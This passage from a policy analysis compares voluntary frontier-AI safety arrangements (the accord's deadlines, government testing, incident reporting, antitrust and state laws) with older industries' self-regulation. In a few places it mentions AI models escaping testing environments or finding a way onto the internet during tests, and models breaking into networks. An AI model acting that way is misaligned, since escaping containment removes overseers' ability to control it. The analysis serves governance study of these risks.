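| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may examine and when the work must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must be working |
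| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | What the minimum is, and whether all six companies share it |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether anyone outside the company will see its conclusions |

The last commitment is weaker than the others. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that a company "will aim" to have its board committee meet. The company could therefore miss the date without breaking its promise.

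The auditor's job is the least clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but in the December statement the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models instead.

The order of the deadlines adds to the uncertainty. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to put minimum standards in place, so an auditor may have little to check the company against at first. The board committee is due to review compliance by the deadline for the standards, so it may first meet before it can see an audit of how well the controls work.

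None of the dated commitments involves testing by CAISSI, so a company could meet every deadline without giving the government access to a model. The accord therefore doesn't replace the testing agreements or make them harder to leave.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of Defense publicly disagreed over the limits Anthropic places on military use of its models. The dispute could have ended Anthropic's cooperation on testing, since its agreement was voluntary and the department belongs to the same administration as the testers.

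There is no sign that Anthropic stopped cooperating with the government. In May the Commerce Department listed the company's testing agreement as ongoing. The week before, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans for vetting models. Anthropic later commented on the draft framework, signed the accord and attended the meeting on December 3.

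The dispute may still have had smaller effects. CAISI renegotiated Anthropic's agreement before May, but it also renegotiated OpenAI's and attributed the changes to the administration's general policy. Burns, the director removed after four days, had come from Anthropic. Axios gave no reason for his removal, so his case is weak evidence that the dispute affected CAISI.

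## How frontier AI arrangements measure up and how they could be strengthened

Anthropic kept working with government testers during its dispute with the Pentagon, but either side could have stopped at any time. The table compares the testing arrangements and the accord with the conditions that mattered in older industries.

| Condition | What exists | What is missing | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
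| Checking and penalties | Government tests of models; outside auditors due by the end of 2026 | A common standard and a penalty for failing it | Audits of Responsible Care's members had no clear effect on pollution |
| Exit costs | Bad publicity and the White House's displeasure | Anything a company would certainly lose | Nuclear operators that leave INPO could lose their insurance |
| Reciprocity | Feedback from testers; threat sharing among six developers | Benefits that participants can count on | The Cyber Threat Alliance requires contributions and has grown |
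| Enforcement protection | No announced protection | A promise not to punish companies for what they report | Airline pilots reported mistakes under such a promise |
| Liability shield | The 2015 cyber-sharing law, which covers cyber threats | Clear coverage of other AI dangers, and permanence | Cyber sharing did not visibly collapse when the law lapsed |
| Government reliability | Testing agreements that survived a change of administration | A stable testing center with a firm legal basis | The EPA closed Performance Track by memorandum |

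### Checking and penalties

Government testers examine the model itself, so they can find dangers that an audit of a company's procedures would miss. But the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) measures what a model can do and doesn't check whether its developer has kept a promise. It also can't penalize anyone for a bad result. The accord's auditors will examine companies' controls, but they have no common standard to apply.

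Auditors would learn more if they could see the government's results. Suppose a company concludes that its model can't break into a well-defended network, and CAISSI's testers then get the model to do so. That would be strong evidence that the company's testing had failed. None of the accord's four commitments provides for sharing the government's results with auditors.

The industry may write a standard itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the project on September 15. The three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier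 AI*, says it is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers are still unclear.

The companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article also reports that the authority's first round of evaluations probably won't include Meta. Auditors at different signatories of the accord could therefore apply different standards.

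An arrangement can penalize poor performance without fines. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), for example, scores each plant and takes poor results to the utility's board. The accord already calls for board committees and regular meetings among the companies, so an auditor could present scores to both. However, the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant resisted this kind of pressure for more than two years, until the regulator shut the plant. Scores would put more pressure on a company if someone outside it could stop a release or a training run.

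### Raising the cost of leaving

A company that left the accord would face awkward questions but keep its customers, its models and its right to sell them. Government agencies could change that by buying AI only from companies that accept testing and audits. The 2015 cyber-sharing law bars agencies from making contracts depend on sharing threat information, but that restriction doesn't cover testing.

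Government contracts give companies only a limited incentive to stay in a voluntary safety arrangement. A company that earns most of its money elsewhere can do without them, and the agency buying a model may want fewer restrictions on it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, was over limits that the company wanted to keep.

Insurance is less promising for now. AI companies have no single mutual insurer like the nuclear operators', so a company that loses its coverage can look for another insurer or cover its own losses. Insurers also have little basis for judging how likely a model is to cause a disaster. Reliable audits could eventually provide that basis, so auditing would probably have to improve first.

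Investors already have some reason to care about safety. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted by Duball, that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". Shareholders could also sue a listed company that falsely tells investors it follows the accord. But investors mainly care about losses to the company, and some might welcome it leaving the accord if that let it release models faster.

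Raising exit costs before improving the checks would give companies a stronger reason to remain signatories, but not to do what they had signed.

### Reciprocity among developers and with the government

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, already runs an exchange with some reciprocity. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that every member had signed. The agreement covers:

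- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats to models, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon

Recipients of shared information may use it only for safety and security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a company may use a rival's report of a jailbreak to improve its own safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used shared information to develop guidance on dangerous prompts.

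The forum's six members are all large AI companies, so each probably has something useful to offer. In this respect the forum resembles the Cyber Threat Alliance more than Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in which most participants may have had little to contribute. But the forum reports no figures for what each member shares and mentions no minimum contribution. A company might share a jailbreak that works on everyone's models but not disclose a dangerous ability that would reveal how far its research had advanced.

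The forum's members also don't match the accord's signatories well. Nvidia and xAI signed but aren't members, while Amazon and Microsoft are members but didn't sign. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. If it asks them to contribute, it can grow without repeating the problem at AIS, where participants could receive data without supplying any.

A broader body could reach companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. According to the think tank FDD (2026), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by Homeland Security. Companies would use it to exchange warnings about AI threats with each other and the government.

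The forum's director told a House subcommittee that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). His organization would benefit from this approach, but the history of cybersecurity information sharing supports part of his argument. It shows that trust takes time to build and that an open system can fill up with data few members can use.

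Developers could exchange sensitive details through the forum, while an AI-ISAC could send practical warnings to hospitals, banks and other users. An independent organization should hold the data, as MITRE does for airlines, because companies may hesitate to give it directly to a government department. The AI-ISAC would also need stable funding. The Multi-State ISAC lost about 70 percent of its members after federal money ended.

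Government testers can offer information that developers can't get from each other. Intelligence agencies may know that foreign hackers are targeting a company before the company does, and classified tests can draw on attack methods that no private tester has seen. But companies can't count on getting the government's assessments. They would have a stronger reason to submit models if the government guaranteed them regular classified briefings and a written assessment by a fixed date.

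Urgent warnings should still go to everyone, because the public would bear much of the harm if foreign hackers stole a non-participant's model. The 2015 law also stops agencies from withholding threat indicators from companies that contribute none. It would be safer to reserve help with testing and detailed analysis as rewards for participants.

### Protected reports of AI incidents

The White House task force has asked companies to report breaches and other failures but has not announced any protection for those that do. A company that discovers a mistake nobody else has noticed therefore has a reason to keep quiet.

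The Frontier Model Forum separates formal incident reports, which go to an authority when an event meets a defined threshold of seriousness, from near misses and other early warnings, which belong in voluntary channels. The forum says openness in those channels "erodes quickly" if companies fear penalties or lawsuits. Airline reporting supports this distinction, since its main value came from revealing mistakes that investigators would otherwise have missed.

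A system modeled on aviation could work as follows:

1. Companies must report serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another organization's computers. Reporting doesn't protect them from punishment for the incident.
2. Companies and their employees may report near misses to a trusted third party. One example would be a model that found a way onto the internet during a test but didn't use it.
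3. The regulator promises not to punish anyone on the basis of a voluntary report, except for crimes, falsification or intentional disregard for safety.
4. The third party removes identifying details, looks for patterns, and sends warnings to developers and government testers.

The forum also doesn't want sharing information to trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would share less if it did. This is reasonable for near misses, but a company shouldn't be able to avoid reporting a serious incident by telling the forum about it. The simplest rule would be that sharing information neither creates nor removes a duty to report it.

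De-identifying reports would be much harder than in aviation, because a few technical details might be enough to identify one of six AI developers, while a report from one of more than 40 airlines can be hard to trace. The third party might have to release only general lessons, or wait until the information was less sensitive.

The exception for intentional disregard would also cause disputes. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarizes, OpenAI ignored security concerns that its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. Regulators would have to decide whether ignoring a warning counts as intentional disregard. They should settle this before companies start reporting, because the FAA's failure to define the same term led to a dispute after a mechanic's death.

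Employees who report problems need protection from their employers as well as from the regulator. Pilots' reporting programs lapsed at four airlines after disputes over company discipline, even though the regulator had promised leniency.

### Antitrust law and lawsuits

AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse". Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

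The antitrust risk depends on what companies want to do together. Warning a rival about a jailbreak does little to reduce competition, but agreeing to delay new models does reduce it. Less competition could improve safety, but it is also why antitrust law might forbid the agreement. A broad exemption could let companies protect their profits in the name of safety, so Congress could limit any exemption to pauses that respond to a specified danger under a government official's supervision.

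An exemption wouldn't make companies keep their word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI developers, hiding new capabilities makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down, so companies would still need a way to check each other's progress.

Distillation attacks copy a model by training another on its answers. Cooperation against them falls between ordinary threat sharing and commercial cooperation. Meserole explains that distillation can transfer the original's abilities without its safeguards, so anyone who downloads the copy may be able to misuse it. The attacks also hurt the developer's business, which gives companies a commercial reason to cooperate against them.

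Developers might need to compare customer data to identify an attacker who uses accounts at several companies. FDD says that existing antitrust guidance excludes information that could reveal business details or affect prices, and that this has made companies cautious. Meserole asks for clearer guidance on antitrust law, export controls and the public release of information that companies voluntarily give the government.

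Congress could expand the cyber-sharing law to cover account details and patterns of questions that suggest distillation, while excluding prices and sales plans. Congress should keep the rule that companies must remove irrelevant personal information, since honest customers may also send models thousands of questions. A separate provision would have to cover dangers unrelated to computer security, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. The law expires on December 11, so Congress would also have to renew it for these protections to last.

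### Can companies rely on the government?

The testing agreements have lasted longer under a new administration than Performance Track did, but the government can still quickly change the terms on which companies operate. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the order behind the hacking tests. The order barred officials from using its provisions to create a mandatory license, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different legal power to impose one on Anthropic.

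The department's letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts "murky". Anthropic withdrew the models from all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

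The government may have had a good reason to act, and the threat evidently produced stronger safeguards. It could also make other companies take White House requests more seriously. But a threat encourages cooperation only if cooperating lets companies avoid the threatened action, and Anthropic's testing agreement didn't protect the company. If companies think that showing the government a powerful model could lead to a sudden ban, they may reveal less.

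In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want Congress to hold AI export controls to the same standards as other AI rules. Congress could also write CAISSI's duties into law and give it a multi-year budget. This would make the center harder to close or redirect, although a later Congress could still cut its funding.

### Laws that support voluntary promises

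Some governments have made parts of the voluntary system enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks.

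The California law punishes a company for breaking the commitments in its framework, but the company can still weaken them if it publishes the changes and its reasons. The law may encourage companies to promise less, since they now risk a fine if they break an ambitious commitment.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Beier and MacCarthy report that Illinois has enacted the first requirement for annual outside audits of large AI models, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company subject to that law would still have to undergo audits if it left the accord.

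The European Union rewards companies for signing its voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply. Those that refuse must show this in some other way and can expect more questions from regulators. When the code appeared in 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both remained subject to the law, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

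This arrangement resembles Denmark's tax rebate for energy-saving agreements, which made signing attractive because not signing was expensive. Companies that don't sign the accord face no similar expense. A US version could make it easier for companies that pass the accord's audits to satisfy part of a federal law.

Several federal proposals would replace state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a developer's blueprint that would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and override the states. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would require outside audits.

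Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and it would rewrite it.

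The requirement to prove imminent danger is the most serious problem. It protects companies from arbitrary bans like the one Anthropic had just experienced, but officials might get the evidence too late. They could have strong grounds for concern that a model could help make weapons without being able to show that anyone was about to use it that way. A temporary stop, followed quickly by a court hearing, would give companies some protection without requiring the government to wait for that proof.

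### Self-regulation and the fear of delay

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favors private evaluators because they can update their methods as quickly as the technology changes, but it doesn't want to leave everything to companies. It proposes several specialist bodies, perhaps one to test for cyber risks and another for biological risks. Each would be under an existing federal agency, and CAISSI would set minimum standards. The government would either make any decision to impose a penalty or block a model itself, or promptly review it.

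Cato prefers this to a single AI version of FINRA because of the history of financial regulation. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept its powers in reserve. Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress greatly expanded the SEC's role. Private bodies still did much of the work, but the government increasingly controlled it. Cato argues that a powerful AI regulator would follow the same path and become as slow as a government agency.

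Specialist bodies would fit some risks better than others. A model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer might face overlapping reviews from several bodies. No existing agency is an obvious supervisor for models that escape human control. Relying on a single regulator would also be difficult. The SEC, for example, knows how to oversee private regulators but lacks the expertise to test AI, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

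Londono (2026), also writing for Cato, welcomed the accord as "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Critics think it is too weak on its own. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

The critics' larger concern is that voluntary pacts delay laws. Some supporters of self-regulation describe the same effect. Aram Gavoor, a law professor quoted in City Journal, writes that companies adopt self-regulation partly "to stave off federal or state intervention", and that effective self-regulation reduces the threat of outside rules. Weak measures can also reduce that threat.

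The accord probably hasn't delayed a federal law much so far. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked. The greater risk is to state laws, which already impose duties. Companies could cite the accord as evidence that those laws are unnecessary, and Congress could override them before it had an adequate replacement. The sponsors of three state laws see this year's accidents as evidence that such laws are needed, calling the accidents a "warning shot" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

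Voluntary promises can also become the basis for law. California built its rules around safety frameworks that leading companies had already begun to publish. NERC's voluntary standards for the electricity grid became mandatory, but only after decades.

### How far the older industries resemble AI

Frontier AI has few companies, which makes an arrangement easier to sustain. Six chief executives can meet in one room, and each can see if another company leaves the arrangement. Each company also has a larger effect on the industry's reputation, which gives it more reason to behave well. But one departure could persuade the other five that restraint no longer makes sense.

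Voluntary safety arrangements are harder to sustain when members compete intensely. Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate areas when they founded INPO, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The Cyber Threat Alliance shows that rivals can share warnings when each gets something back. But giving up a lead is a much larger sacrifice than sharing warnings, and competition was one reason Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

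Rapid change in AI makes voluntary arrangements harder to maintain because promises go out of date quickly. A company that expects the next year to decide who leads the industry will also place less value on later cooperation. But rapid change gives voluntary standards one advantage over statutes, since companies can revise them without waiting for Congress.

Foreign rivals also make these arrangements harder to sustain, because companies outside an arrangement can undercut its members. The accord doesn't bind Chinese developers, and the testing framework excludes open models. But foreign attacks can encourage US companies to cooperate on security, as their shared interest in stopping distillation suggests.

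AI has no agreed measure of safety, whereas researchers could evaluate Responsible Care by comparing toxic releases. The lack of a measure may help an arrangement last, because nobody can easily prove that a member has failed, but it also makes the arrangement much less likely to work. Koonin treats the difficulty of verification as a hard limit on any system of AI governance. INPO's scores suggest a partial answer, since experts can grade a plant consistently even though no single number captures its safety.

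Voluntary arrangements are harder to sustain when few small accidents precede a large one, because members may see no benefit from precautions and gradually lose interest. Airlines can learn from thousands of unstable landings that end safely. For AI, the problem varies by type of danger. Escapes from testing environments have already provided several warnings in 2026, and developers could learn from them through a reporting system. The first successful use of a model to make a biological weapon might come without similar warnings, so developers would have to rely on tests of what their models can do.
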